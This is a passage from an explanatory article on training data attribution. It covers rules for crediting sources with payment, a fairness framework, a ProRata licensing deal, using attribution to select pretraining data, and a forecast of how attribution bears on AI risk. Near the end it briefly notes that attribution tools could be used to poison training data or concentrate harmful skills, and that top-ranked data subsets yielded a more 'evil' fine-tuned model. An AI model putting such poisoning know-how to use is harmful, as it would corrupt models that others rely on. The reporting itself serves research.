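Wührl and colleagues presented their framework at FAccT 2026, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. It distinguishes three possible grounds for giving credit: the output resembles a source, the source influenced the model, or the company used the source at all. The choice among these grounds can matter more than the accuracy of any estimate. Suppose a company has $8 to divide for the bridge answer, and reference work B is older than C.

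| Rule | Archive A | Reference work B | Reference work C | Cookery forum D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest source that states the date | $0 | $8 | $0 | $0 |
| In proportion to removal effects | $8 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| In proportion to Shapley values | $2 | $3 | $3 | $0 |
| Equal fee for any use in training | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 |

Every row could rest on perfectly accurate information. Choosing between them is a question of fairness and bargaining, and the framework treats it that way. It has three steps:

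1. Identify the use and the people it affects, who may include creators, publishers, platforms, AI companies and readers.
2. Negotiate what attribution should achieve. A novelist may want money, while an academic may prefer citations.
3. Decide what needs credit, which ground for credit applies and how to rank the sources.

In one hypothetical example, the developer of a writing assistant pays a licence fee for all the training data, plus a tiny amount whenever a suggestion closely resembles a rare idea in someone's work. This extra payment is larger if the user adopts the idea. Because the extra payments depend on resemblance, the scheme wouldn't need to estimate influence.

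Wührl and colleagues discuss a real agreement that doesn't rely on tracing outputs back through training. ProRata, an AI company that says it shares half of its revenue with content partners, made a deal with an organisation representing 99 per cent of Danish news organisations. ProRata's system retrieves news articles when it answers a question, so it can credit the articles it used. The deal shows that publishers and an AI company can agree on a form of attribution, but it doesn't settle how to pay for what a model learned in training. Wührl and colleagues also warn that reliable valuation wouldn't by itself correct the imbalance of power between individual authors and large companies.

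### Choosing training data

Attribution could help developers choose what to train on. Matlin and colleagues argue that its main value for pretraining would be in finding properties that make data useful, such as a particular structure or kind of content. A ranking of documents applies to the run it came from, but developers could look for a useful property in any new collection. Matlin and colleagues propose comparing this approach with simpler ways of choosing data, giving each the same total compute, including any used to find the properties. They say their position fails if attribution doesn't perform better.

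One result from Kowal and colleagues suggests that counterfactual cluster estimation may not easily outperform other methods. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on real conversations from OpenAssistant, a public dataset, and measured how well it followed instructions and how "evil" its answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on all the data raised the instruction score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The best filter was the 57-second method, which doesn't estimate the effect of removing any data. It gave the same instruction score using only 5 per cent of the data, with an evil score of 0.8.

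The same tools can make models worse. Kowal and colleagues found that training on the top-ranked 10 to 20 per cent of a mixed dataset could produce a more "evil" model than training on all of it. Matlin and colleagues warn that people could use attribution to poison training data or concentrate harmful skills.

*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), written in June 2024, was fairly cautious about how much attribution could reduce extreme risks from AI. It considered technical safety research the most promising use, because attribution might help researchers understand how models work. It expected social uses, such as royalties and outside audits, to do little to reduce large-scale risk, and noted that better attribution might increase risk by speeding up AI development. It also predicted that efficient and accurate attribution for the largest models was two to five years away, or between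 mid-2026 and mid-2029.
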